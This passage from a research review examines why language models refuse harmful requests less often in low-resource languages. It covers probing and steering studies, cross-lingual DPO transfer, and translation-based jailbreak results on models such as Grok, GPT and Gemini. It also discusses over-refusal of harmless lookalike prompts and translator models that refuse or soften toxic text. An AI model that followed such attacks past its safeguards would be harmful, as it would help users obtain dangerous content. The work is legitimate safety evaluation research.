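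The failures they classified were mostly "mixed", with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weakened. A few in the lowest tier were failures to represent the harm in the first place. They found no case in which a model represents the harm strongly but something suppresses the refusal. The phrase "recognises the harm but does not refuse" is therefore a bit too strong for these results. It is more accurate to say that the models represent the harm too weakly to produce a refusal.

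### A cutoff in the wrong place

Aziz and colleagues offer the best evidence for the view, because their main test used no low-resource languages in training. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource ones, and checked whether it separated harmful from harmless prompts in the others. They used three models closely related to those that Ifebi and colleagues tested, with Gemma 2 in place of Aya.

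On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet the direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them. In some languages, the AUC was high but the refusal rate was very low.

The level of the scores had changed. Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. In English, harmful prompts average 8 and harmless ones 2, so the cutoff works. In Swahili, they average 4 and 1. A cutoff of 2.5 would separate the Swahili prompts quite well, but the model still uses 5 and answers most of the harmful ones. The problem in this example is calibration, so retraining the model to understand Swahili would take more effort than necessary.

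Aziz and colleagues tested the idea by choosing a new cutoff for each language. One or two harmful prompts and as many harmless ones were often enough to make classification more accurate. They then built a slightly more complex classifier and used it to steer the model, adding the harmfulness direction when the classifier flagged a prompt and removing it otherwise. With 32 examples of each kind per language, the refusal rate for harmful prompts exceeded that for harmless ones by 54.5 percentage points on average, compared with about 34 points (43.9% minus 9.8%) in the unmodified models. Qwen and Gemma improved even when the cutoff came entirely from high-resource languages, but Llama needed examples in the target language.

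This is a substantial gain for 64 short examples and no training. But some prompts still got no refusal after the researchers added the direction, and they had to add more of it in lower tiers. The judge also recorded only whether a reply was a refusal, so some of the 56% of low-resource requests that the models didn't refuse may have got garbled replies with nothing harmful in them. The low refusal rate for harmless prompts doesn't rule this out, because a garbled reply to a harmless question isn't a refusal either.

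### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The harmless prompts in PolyRefuse are ordinary instructions that don't resemble the harmful ones. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) argue that this makes the test too easy. When they built a similar test, a classifier that looked only at prompt length reached an AUC of 0.69. A probe might therefore do well partly by detecting differences in style.

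They trained probes on English activations and applied them to nine other languages, using two sets of prompts. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions in the first set and came from XSTest in the second. XSTest is a test of over-refusal whose safe prompts resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The paper describes both halves of the second set as safe, apparently by mistake, since XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. With ordinary instructions, the probes' AUC in Qwen2.5 was at least 0.977 in every language. The table shows how much it fell with the XSTest prompts.

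| Fall in AUC | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.276 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.251 |

In Qwen2.5, this left an AUC of about 0.79 for Telugu and Swahili but 0.56 for Amharic, which is little better than guessing. Balani and Panda conclude that both the cutoff and the representation of harm itself degrade in low-resource languages.

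Bad translation is the obvious alternative explanation, particularly as the researchers used a small translation model. They translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored almost the same, but AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. This check could miss some errors, because a word-for-word translation of "kill a process" could lose its harmless sense in Telugu and still translate back into perfect English. But such errors could also occur in Arabic and Vietnamese, where AUC fell very little, so they probably don't explain the whole result.

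How the model splits words into tokens may matter too. Qwen2.5 uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original. When Balani and Panda controlled for this ratio and translation quality, the effect of resource tier was no longer statistically significant. But Hindi needs about as many tokens as Amharic and lost far less. Nine languages, only three of them low-resource, are too few to tell which factor is responsible.

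These findings contradict those of Aziz and colleagues less than the titles suggest. To refuse a blatantly harmful request, a model only has to tell it apart from ordinary questions. The activations usually contain enough information for that, even in Amharic, but the models fail to use it. If a developer lowered the cutoff for refusal to make use of this information, the model would refuse more harmful requests in Telugu, but also many harmless questions that mention killing or poison. Aziz and colleagues measured over-refusal on PolyRefuse's harmless prompts, which would mostly fail to reveal these mistaken refusals.

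### How much of the English signal survives

Oppong and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion from their measurements in four African languages. They subtract the average activation for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a difference r_en for English and r_ℓ for each other language. The share of the English difference that survives is then:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\ell}}{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

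The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A language whose difference matched the English one exactly would score 100%. For Swahili in Llama 3.1, the top of the fraction is 4.7303 and the bottom is 17.3232, so the retained share is 27.3%.

The 27% reflects both the direction and the length of the Swahili difference. Its cosine similarity with the English difference is 0.46, an angle of about 62 degrees, and it is only about 59% as long. Multiplying 0.46 by 0.59 gives 27%. A low share can therefore mean that harmful prompts differ from safe ones in another direction than in English, that they differ less, or both.

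| Retained share | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Swahili in Llama is the only one of the twelve pairs above 10%. The other eleven average 0.2%. Six of them are negative, meaning harmful prompts scored slightly lower than safe ones along the English direction.

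Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but that this encoding doesn't lead to refusal. The retained share can't establish this, because it compares activations on unsafe and safe prompts without accounting for which prompts the model refused. A share near zero means that the English signal is missing. The model might represent the harm in some other way or not represent it at all.

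The argument that the model understands the harmful prompts relies partly on a second version of each prompt, which native speakers rewrote to suit the local culture. Within each language, the literal and rewritten prompts differed from safe prompts in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996. But both calculations subtract the same average for safe prompts. If the harmful prompts were simply a different kind of text from the safe ones, the two results would be similar whether or not the model understood either version.

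The harmful and safe prompts came from different kinds of text. The harmful ones were mainly translated questions from the Do-Not-Answer safety test. The safe Twi prompts came from a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences, those in the other three African languages came from instruction datasets, and the English ones came from a dataset built for prompt safety. The formula may therefore partly measure differences between datasets.

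This could explain a direct conflict with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5 at almost the same layer. A retained share just below zero means harmful prompts score no higher on average than safe ones, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC well above chance. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same prompts in every language, so their comparison is more reliable, even though its harmless prompts were easy to tell from the harmful ones.

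The qualitative evidence is no clearer. Oppong and colleagues cite a Swahili reply from Mistral as a case where the model plainly understood a harmful request and complied. But in the note beside that exchange, the native speakers wrote that the model had not understood the literal version of the request and had only a limited grasp of the rewritten one.

The paper also estimates that the models had, on average, about a 1% chance of beginning a reply with a standard refusal phrase. This is closer to a measure of behaviour, but it misses refusals in unexpected languages because the list of phrases covers only English and the local languages. Models often replied to Twi prompts in French, for example.

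### Forcing a refusal

If a model recognises harm in a language but the signal is weak, strengthening it should restore refusals. Ivanova added the English direction to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 25% to 1% in Belarusian. In two languages with far fewer resources, compliance fell from about 90% to about 42%.

The model can evidently refuse in those two languages. But adding the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so a restored refusal is weak evidence that the model had recognised the harm.

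In a second experiment, which is more informative about those earlier steps, Ivanova computed new directions from prompts in each language and removed them in turn. Removing the Belarusian direction worked nearly as well as removing the English one in most cases. Removing the directions from the two lower-resource languages did not reliably reduce refusals anywhere, and one of them lowered compliance in its own language from 88% to 72% when removed. If the model had clearly distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones in these two languages, subtracting one average from the other should have given a usable direction.

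The recognition view could still be correct. In one of the two languages, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts most closely resembled the English one at layers 35 to 40, well after layer 30, which Ivanova used. The signal may therefore exist but arrive too late to affect refusal. The study covers only one model, though. People who knew related languages checked the translations, so some of the apparent weakness could also come from badly translated prompts.

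### Does English preference training carry over?

A shared refusal mechanism should also make safety training in one language effective in others. The most striking success is on a related problem, toxic text. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train several models on 24,576 English preference pairs, each with a harmless continuation of a prompt as the chosen response and a toxic one as the rejected response. They then had the models continue each of a set of provocative prompts 25 times, in 17 languages, and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation.

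| Prompts with a toxic continuation | Before | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained less than 2% of those models' parameters. The continuations also became somewhat less fluent and, in most models, less varied.

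To find out why the training transferred, Li and colleagues looked for neurons in mGPT that promoted toxic words. Using English prompts, they identified 36 out of 196,608. These neurons were active after toxic prompts in many languages, and several raised the probability of related words in more than one language. Reducing their activity directly, without any training, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO had also reduced the activity of these neurons. This is causal evidence that toxicity in different languages involves a shared mechanism that English training can affect.

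English DPO tended to reduce toxicity more in languages whose sentences mGPT matched more reliably to their English translations. Li and colleagues gave the model 200 sentences in each language and measured how often its internal representation of a sentence was closest to that of the correct translation. This rate had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages (0.73² ≈ 0.53).

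Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech were among the languages that benefited least, which Li and colleagues partly attribute to the small amount of text in those languages in mGPT's pretraining data. This explanation is close to the poor-comprehension view. Training in English affects other languages through shared representations, which a model learns from pretraining text.

Refusals may not transfer as well as this. A model can avoid toxic continuations by suppressing certain words and themes, while refusing requires inferring what the user wants. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier findings of limited transfer for refusals. All 17 languages were also high- or medium-resource, because the tool that scored toxicity didn't support others.

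Oppong and colleagues cite Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) and Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) as evidence that English preference training and English reward models can improve safety in other languages, but note that this work relied heavily on literal translations and on medium- and high-resource languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues' conflicting results for two Llama models suggest that the amount of transfer varies even between models of the same family.

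Damage to a model's safety also transfers between languages. Ifebi and colleagues report that Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a model to be unsafe in one language made it less safe in others, and traced the effect to about 20% of the model's parameters. That fits a shared mechanism, and a bad batch of safety data in one language could therefore make a model less safe in many others.

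### Where this view and poor comprehension part ways

Both views predict fewer refusals in languages with less training data, so attack success rates alone can't show which is right. Their predictions differ once the model is trained on a small amount of safety data. If the model already recognises the harm, a few dozen examples should be enough to correct its threshold for refusing, and it should then refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar. If it barely understands the language, the same examples should either change little or make it refuse almost indiscriminately. Its replies before this training should also differ, with coherent harmful answers if it understood the request and vague or irrelevant ones if it didn't.

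High-resource languages offer little to argue about. Models mostly refuse in them, and probes trained on English work almost perfectly.

In medium-resource languages, the evidence favours the view that models recognise harm but do not refuse. Aziz and colleagues found refusal rates 9 points lower than in high-resource languages, yet the English probe still reached an AUC between 0.93 and 0.98 in Arabic, Hindi and Vietnamese when Balani and Panda used lookalikes. Results for most of the mid-low tier in *Minionese* also support this view. A model that can make such fine distinctions doesn't need to learn the language before it can refuse in it.

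The results for Swahili and Telugu partly support both views. In these languages, the model's activations differ between blatantly harmful requests and ordinary instructions, so in some of the failures the information needed to refuse is present but the model doesn't act on it. The activations separate harmful requests from harmless lookalikes much less well, and training on new refusals alone wouldn't fix that.

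For the lowest-resource languages, poor comprehension is the better explanation. The accuracy of probes trained in these languages falls towards chance in late layers. In Amharic, the English probe barely separates harmful prompts from similar-looking harmless ones, and the directions Ivanova computed from her two lowest-resource languages were useless. The main evidence against this explanation is that Aziz and colleagues could still separate plainly harmful prompts from plainly harmless ones in Amharic and Yoruba.

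These boundaries depend on the model as well as the language. Aziz and colleagues found that, in the same six low-resource languages, Gemma 2 refused 70% of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 33% and Qwen2.5 29%. Differences between models could also explain why Self-Defence worked on ChatGPT while safety training in a single low-resource language barely helped Llama 2. ChatGPT probably had a signal that training could strengthen, but Llama 2 may not have had one.

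Before paying for much data, a developer can check which case applies by running a few hundred translated prompts, half harmful and half harmless, through the model and testing whether a probe separates the two halves. The harmless half should include lookalikes, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a fluent speaker should write or check them. If the probe separates the two halves, a small set of examples may be enough. If it separates only the blatant cases, training only on harmful requests and refusals will mostly teach the model to refuse more often, so the training data also needs lookalikes with proper answers.

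## The view that the gap has closed or reversed in newer models

Missing safety examples, poor comprehension and a weak link between recognising harm and refusing are rival explanations of the gap. Most of the evidence for them comes from GPT models released in 2023 or from small open models. Some later commercial models seem to refuse harmful requests about as often in translation as in English, or more often, and the explanations matter less if the gap has gone.

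If the gap had closed or reversed in newer models generally, a developer would gain little from generating thousands of refusals in Swahili. Translating English safety data could even do harm if the model that wrote the responses is least safe in English.

### Sixteen models in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, provide the main evidence for a reversal. They sent the 315 MultiJail prompts, in all ten languages, to commercial models from five families. Each model received every prompt ten times at each of up to four levels of output randomness. They call each combination of model and randomness level a "configuration".

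This produced about 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 scored them from 5 (a clear refusal) down to 1 (step-by-step help with the harm), or 0 if they were invalid. Zhang and colleagues treated scores of 4 and 5 as safe and scores of 1 to 3 as unsafe.

| Family | Models | Configurations | Unsafe replies, all ten languages | Configurations most unsafe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
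| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe replies more often in English than in any other language. But configurations of the same model are nearly identical. On Zhang and colleagues' scale of general safety, they differed by an average of 0.044, compared with 0.465 for different models with similar unsafe rates. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, English had the highest unsafe rate for 6 of 16 models. The proportion is almost the same, but six models are much weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be.

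Grok accounts for most of the reversal. All 16 configurations of its four models were among the 22 whose unsafe rate was highest in English, and they are the main reason English had the highest unsafe rate of the ten languages overall. No GPT or Gemini configuration had its highest unsafe rate in English, and the GPT and Claude models were generally safer in English than in the other languages.

The sample is also weak evidence about the most capable models, because most of these 16 are the cheaper versions that companies sell alongside their flagships, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a few date from 2024.

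### Separating the sources of an unsafe reply

An unsafe rate doesn't show whether the model, the language or the particular prompt was to blame. Zhang and colleagues try to separate these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Here the students are models, the questions are prompts, and a correct answer is a safe reply. The probability that model *j* replies safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

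$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The terms are:

- θ, the model's general safety.
- δ, how much safer or less safe that model is in this language than in English.
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ, how much harder the language makes prompts in general, for every model.
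- τ, the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this one language.
- α, how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. Suppose a model has θ = 0.92, the average that Zhang and colleagues report, and gets a fairly easy prompt with β = −2 and α = 1. In English, the difference inside the brackets is 0.92 + 2 = 2.92, and the probability of a safe reply is 0.95. In a language with γ = 0.3 and with δ and τ at zero, the difference drops to 2.62 and the probability to 0.93. If the prompt is unusually difficult in that language, with τ = 1.5, the difference drops to 1.12 and the probability to 0.75, so the model fails about a quarter of the time instead of one time in fourteen.

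The size of the effect depends heavily on α. With α = 2.72, the average in the study, the last two probabilities would be above 0.99 and about 0.95.

In the formula, a reversal is a positive δ that outweighs γ and τ. The Grok models that answer without reasoning first had an average θ of −0.36, which gives the example prompt a 0.84 chance of a safe reply in English. With γ = 0.3 and, say, δ = 0.8, the chance rises to 0.89 in the other language, even though prompts in that language are generally harder for models.

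Separating γ from τ requires prompts that are about equally difficult in every language once the language's general effect is removed. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test to choose 40 of these "anchors" and assumed their τ was close to zero. In simulations where half the prompts were harder in translation and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable, which is worse than picking at random. With a mixture of harder and easier prompts like the one estimated from the real data, the figure was 27%. The estimates of τ are therefore somewhat fragile, but the reversal doesn't depend on them, because it also appears in the raw unsafe rates.

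The formula accurately predicted replies the researchers had held back, even in a language it had not been fitted to. For a model family it had not been fitted to, a simple table of how often other models failed on each prompt in each language was slightly more accurate than the formula. So the results for Grok are a weak guide to how another company's models will behave.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between the other explanations. A model trained on too few Swahili safety examples and a model that is poor at Swahili could both have the same negative δ. A developer can use the formula to find where a model is weak, but still has to find out why.

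### What the reversal consists of

| Unsafe replies | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 Grok configurations | 22.0% | 12.3% |
| Eight without reasoning | 35.4% | 18.8% |
| Eight with reasoning | 10.0% | 6.8% |

Bengali was the safest of the ten languages for Grok. Its rate of unsafe responses across the three low-resource languages averaged 14.1%, very close to ChatGPT's 14.92% for the same prompts and languages in 2023. The judges and scoring rules differ, so the match may be partly luck. But in English, ChatGPT's rate was under 1%, while Grok's was 22%. Grok's "reversal" therefore seems to come from unreliable refusals in English rather than unusually reliable ones in Bengali.

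A similar comparison for GPT models suggests less progress than "closed" implies. The 2023 results from Deng and colleagues average 9.2% for ChatGPT and 5.5% for GPT-4 across all ten languages. The newer, smaller GPT models range from 4.2% to 6.6%, which is better than the old ChatGPT but not clearly better than the old GPT-4.

Grok might have looked safer in languages such as Javanese because it couldn't read them, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini check its replies for signs that it had failed to understand the language. GPT-4.1 mini flagged 2.2% of replies in the three low-resource languages. Removing those replies raised the average unsafe rate in these languages only from 14.1% to 14.5%, and the English rate was still 6 to 10 points higher than the rate in each of them. GPT-4.1 mini also flagged 0.6% of replies to English prompts, which Grok surely understood, so some of the flags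 were probably false alarms.

This answers the simplest version of the objection, but a subtler version is that Grok understood the requests and could write only vague answers. The check counted any engagement as understanding, and a reply with only general, unusable information could score 4 and count as safe. However, the researchers read 300 pairs of prompts and replies from the reversed configurations, and report detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

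Errors by the judge, GPT-5.2, are unlikely to explain the whole difference either. It agreed with human labels less closely in Bengali than in English, though this was measured on only 30 replies per language. But if Grok were really as unsafe in Bengali as in English, the judge would have had to miss about 44% of the harmful Bengali replies while catching all the harmful English ones.

The prompts are a bigger problem for the smaller reversals. When GPT-5.2 rated how harmful the English prompts looked, it judged 45 of the 315 to be mostly or entirely harmless. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. The scoring scale had no score for a helpful answer to a harmless question, so the judge may have marked some good answers as unsafe. For the reasoning versions of Grok, the gap of 3.2 points between English and Bengali is about ten prompts. A greater willingness to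 answer harmless-looking questions in English could explain a gap of that size, but not a rate of 35%.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a sample of XSafety and again found that English was the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of the group and eight GPT ones had replaced them. The reversal therefore isn't confined to Grok or to MultiJail, though changing the prompts can change which language is worst for half of one family and two-thirds of another. XSafety contains neither Swahili nor Javanese, and the researchers ran its prompts only once, so it is a weak test of low-resource languages in particular.

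They have no explanation for the reversal. They suggest that the companies may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety. That would fit the differences between model families but wouldn't by itself explain why one model behaves differently in two languages.

### Weaknesses that an average can hide

A model's refusals may be less dependable in a low-resource language even when its average unsafe rate there is no higher. Across the 16 models, low-resource languages had more prompts that sometimes drew a refusal and sometimes an unsafe reply, and English had the fewest.

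Two languages can have the same average unsafe rate and still differ a great deal in how well the model resists repeated attempts. Suppose that in English one prompt in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, while in Swahili every prompt succeeds one time in ten. Both languages have an unsafe rate of 10%. After ten independent tries at each prompt, 10% of the English prompts have succeeded at least once, compared with about 65% of the Swahili prompts.

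Particular prompts can also be much harder in one language than the overall difference suggests. Excluding the anchors, τ outweighed the language's general effect for 44% and 34% of prompts in the two languages with the least web text, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven. Zhang and colleagues propose using these prompt-language pairs to decide where a model needs more training.

A developer who follows this advice should check the translations first. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translated prompts and found noticeable problems in 11%, even though MultiJail's translators were also native speakers. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it mattered for the extreme cases. Six of the worst translations were among the prompts with very high τ, including one that turned a question about stealing a car into one about warming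 it up.

The same question, in seven languages, accounts for seven of the fifteen highest values of τ. The finding that theft prompts vary most between languages largely depends on it. Among the hundred highest values, those for theft average 4.02, but without these seven the average falls to about 2.1, lower than for most other kinds of harm. These seven values come from one badly translated sentence, so they are not a good reason to generate thousands of refusals about theft.

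The native speakers examined 30 prompts that still had extreme τ despite being accurately translated. They judged that 12 either involved a concept foreign to the culture, such as the American social security number, or sounded less threatening in the target language. These are too few to establish a general cause, but they suggest that better translation alone would not remove every outlier.

### Plain translation after 2023

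A weaker claim than reversal is that translating a request no longer helps much in getting past a refusal. Marx and Dunaiski tested this by machine-translating MultiJail prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, sending them to seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, and labelling the replies by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies more than 10% of the time in any of the languages, and its highest rate was 17.4%. Multi-turn conversations produced harmful replies far more often, in English as well as in translation, so the low rates apply only to single requests.

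The researchers conclude that translation alone is no longer enough to get past the safeguards of current models. They used only 47 prompts, so each harmful reply adds about 2 percentage points to the harmful-reply rate. The difference in this rate between languages was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. English still had the lowest rate for every model, even the Grok and DeepSeek models, which is consistent with a small remaining gap and does not support a reversal.

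The 47 prompts were also atypical. Marx and Dunaiski translated every prompt back into English and kept only those that scored well above average on three measures of similarity to the original. This removes garbled prompts, which should make the attack stronger. But the prompts that machine translation preserves best are probably also the plainest, with little slang, and those may be easier for models to refuse.

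To show how much models have improved, Marx and Dunaiski cite a rate of 83.49% for Swahili in the 2023 tests of ChatGPT by Deng and colleagues. That comparison is almost certainly wrong, because rates around 80% occurred only with the added English jailbreak instruction, which Marx and Dunaiski did not use. For translated requests alone, the 2023 rates were between 8% and 28%, depending on the low-resource language, and Marx and Dunaiski found rates under 10% for most models. That may be a real improvement, but it is much smaller than a fall from 83%.

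In other tests, too, whether the gap has closed or reversed depends on the model. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 harmful requests in English, Welsh and Tamil. They counted a request as successful if any of three attempts scored above zero on StrongREJECT.

| Successful requests | English | Welsh and Tamil, average |
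|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 0% |

Both Gemini models resisted every translated request, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did equally well in translation and in English. However, the published error margins imply only about 50 requests in each of the two low-resource languages, so Gemini could comply with a few per cent of such requests and still have complied with none in the test. Gemini may also have misunderstood some requests, since the models on average properly understood only 45% of the written instructions in Welsh and Tamil. Misunderstanding could explain part of what Broomfield and colleagues describe as Gemini's exceptionally strong defences.

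*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful prompts across nine configurations that put different parts of the prompt in different languages. A Mistral model's refusal rate varied more. The language swaps used Spanish and Chinese, so the study shows that a newer small model can reliably refuse mixed-language prompts when the languages are well-resourced, which earlier models often failed to do.

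### What developers report

Developers could settle much of this by publishing refusal rates for each language, but the figures they give for recent models are less useful. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, comes closest. It reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of single harmful requests, with minimal differences between English, French, Russian, Mandarin, Arabic, Hindi and Korean. This is good evidence that the gap is nearly closed in those languages, but none of them is low-resource by the thresholds of Deng and colleagues.

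For multilingual safety, Google reports the change from an earlier model instead of a rate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has one line on the subject, which gives a difference of 0.11 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives a difference of 0.1 points from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such small changes in an average over several languages don't show how the languages compare. If the older model refused less often in one language, the newer one may well do the same.

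xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes thousands of harmful queries in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. The main measure is how often the model answers queries it should refuse. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuses the same evaluation. A single rate over all six languages would hide exactly the kind of reversal that Zhang and colleagues found in other Grok models. xAI also says that it trains on a mixture of synthetic and production data, so if the synthetic part includes English replies from an earlier Grok, their quality matters for every language the company translates them into.

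OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. The card sorts its tests of difficult requests by kind of harm, and its fixed set of jailbreaks covers biological, violent and cybersecurity requests. To test whether the improvement generalises, OpenAI took half of these jailbreaks from an attacking model that had not supplied any training data. This is a sensible test of unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't measure whether the improvement extends to low-resource languages such as Swahili.

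None of these figures is a refusal rate for a low-resource language. Such a rate would also need updating with each release, because refusals don't always improve. For example, Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models.

### Where a gap remains

Claims that the gap has closed are most accurate for high- and medium-resource languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that even among these languages, safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English.

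Models do worse in languages with less text. *AfriGuard* (2026) measured refusals of unsafe prompts in ten African languages and found low rates in most of them, with Amharic and Swahili among the few exceptions. The models it tested refused the same prompts more often in English translation. Some of the difference may come from how the study detected refusals. A second classifier, built for the study, found higher refusal rates in the African languages than the first, perhaps because it could process long replies in full.

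Aziz and colleagues found the large gap in small open models from 2024, so their result doesn't contradict the better results for commercial models. But developers who build assistants for African or South Asian languages often start from small open models, so they still face the gap and the question of what causes it.

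## Whether AI-written and AI-judged safety data can be trusted in a low-resource language

A developer who finds that a small open model rarely refuses harmful requests in Tamil or Yoruba will usually have little safety data in those languages. The cheap solution is to have one model write or translate the examples, another rank the responses and a third discard the bad ones. Researchers have tested parts of this process, though mostly in languages with far more text than Yoruba. The results are good for straightforward harmful requests and much worse for slang, insults and anything that needs subtle judgement.

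### Translators that refuse or soften

Safety data is unusually hard to translate because the translator is often a language model trained to avoid harmful text, and such models often refuse to translate it. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) translated English training data into Hindi for *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*. They used the largest Llama 3.1 model for most of the data, and a model judge preferred its translations to Google's. To avoid refusals, they translated all the unsafe text, about 5% of the total, with Google, so they translated the examples that teach refusal using the translator they considered worse.

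Failed translations can also be hard to spot. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to translate seven English benchmarks into 11 languages. In two of the benchmarks, 978 of 6,820 translations failed automatic checks at first, and retries fixed all but four. But 1.2% of the translations audited across the collection had passed the checks and were still in English. A developer who drops failed translations may also lose the most harmful prompts, because a translator is most likely to refuse those.

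Softening is harder to detect than refusal. Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, tried to prevent it when translating online comments from Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore that mixes in Malay, Hokkien and other languages. They wanted the Chinese, Malay and Tamil translations to be as offensive as the originals. Three models each translated 20 sentences, and over three rounds annotators chose the best translation of each sentence or wrote their own. GPT-4o mini then translated more comments using the selected translations as examples, and other annotators rated 200 of the results from 1 to 5.

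| | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning versions written by a model, out of 20 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Human rating of GPT-4o mini's translations | 3.83 | 4.09 | 2.49 |
| Human rating of the winning versions | 4.07 | 4.08 | 3.30 |
| Similarity to the original after translation back into Singlish, out of 100 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 80.5 |

In Chinese, Malay and Tamil, annotators usually preferred a human translation to the models' translations, although in Malay this was partly because they liked colloquial spellings. Given good examples, GPT-4o mini came close to the preferred translations in Chinese and matched them in Malay. In Tamil, it often softened insults or replaced them with polite forms, even when the literal meaning was right. Only two people rated the Tamil translations, and they rated harshly, so the true difference between languages may be smaller.

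The last row is a reason to doubt automatic translation checks, since Tamil had the highest similarity score and the lowest human rating. The two measures used different sentences, so they aren't strictly comparable, but back-translation could explain the mismatch. A model that translates polite Tamil back into Singlish may restore the lost slang because Singlish normally contains it, which makes the Tamil look faithful. *Lost in Localization* (2025), which describes a safety benchmark for Singapore, reports that most standard translation models either clean up toxic text or misread regional slang. People verified the benchmark's translations at several stages.

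### Training on translated data

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier that the Singapore government uses to screen text for harmful content. The researchers had GPT-4o mini translate local comments into Malay and Tamil, but adding the translations to the training data made the classifier less accurate, so they took them out. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that GPT-4o mini had lost the comments' toxicity or misunderstood their context.

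Tan and colleagues found that local text was much more useful than other data. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone and 81.5 for both together. Some of the English datasets made the classifier worse, in one case by as much as 30%, so even untranslated data can be unhelpful. They did keep about 2,100 examples in which GPT-4o mini had rewritten a local comment as a question to a chatbot. For these, the model started from something a Singaporean had written and didn't have to change the language.

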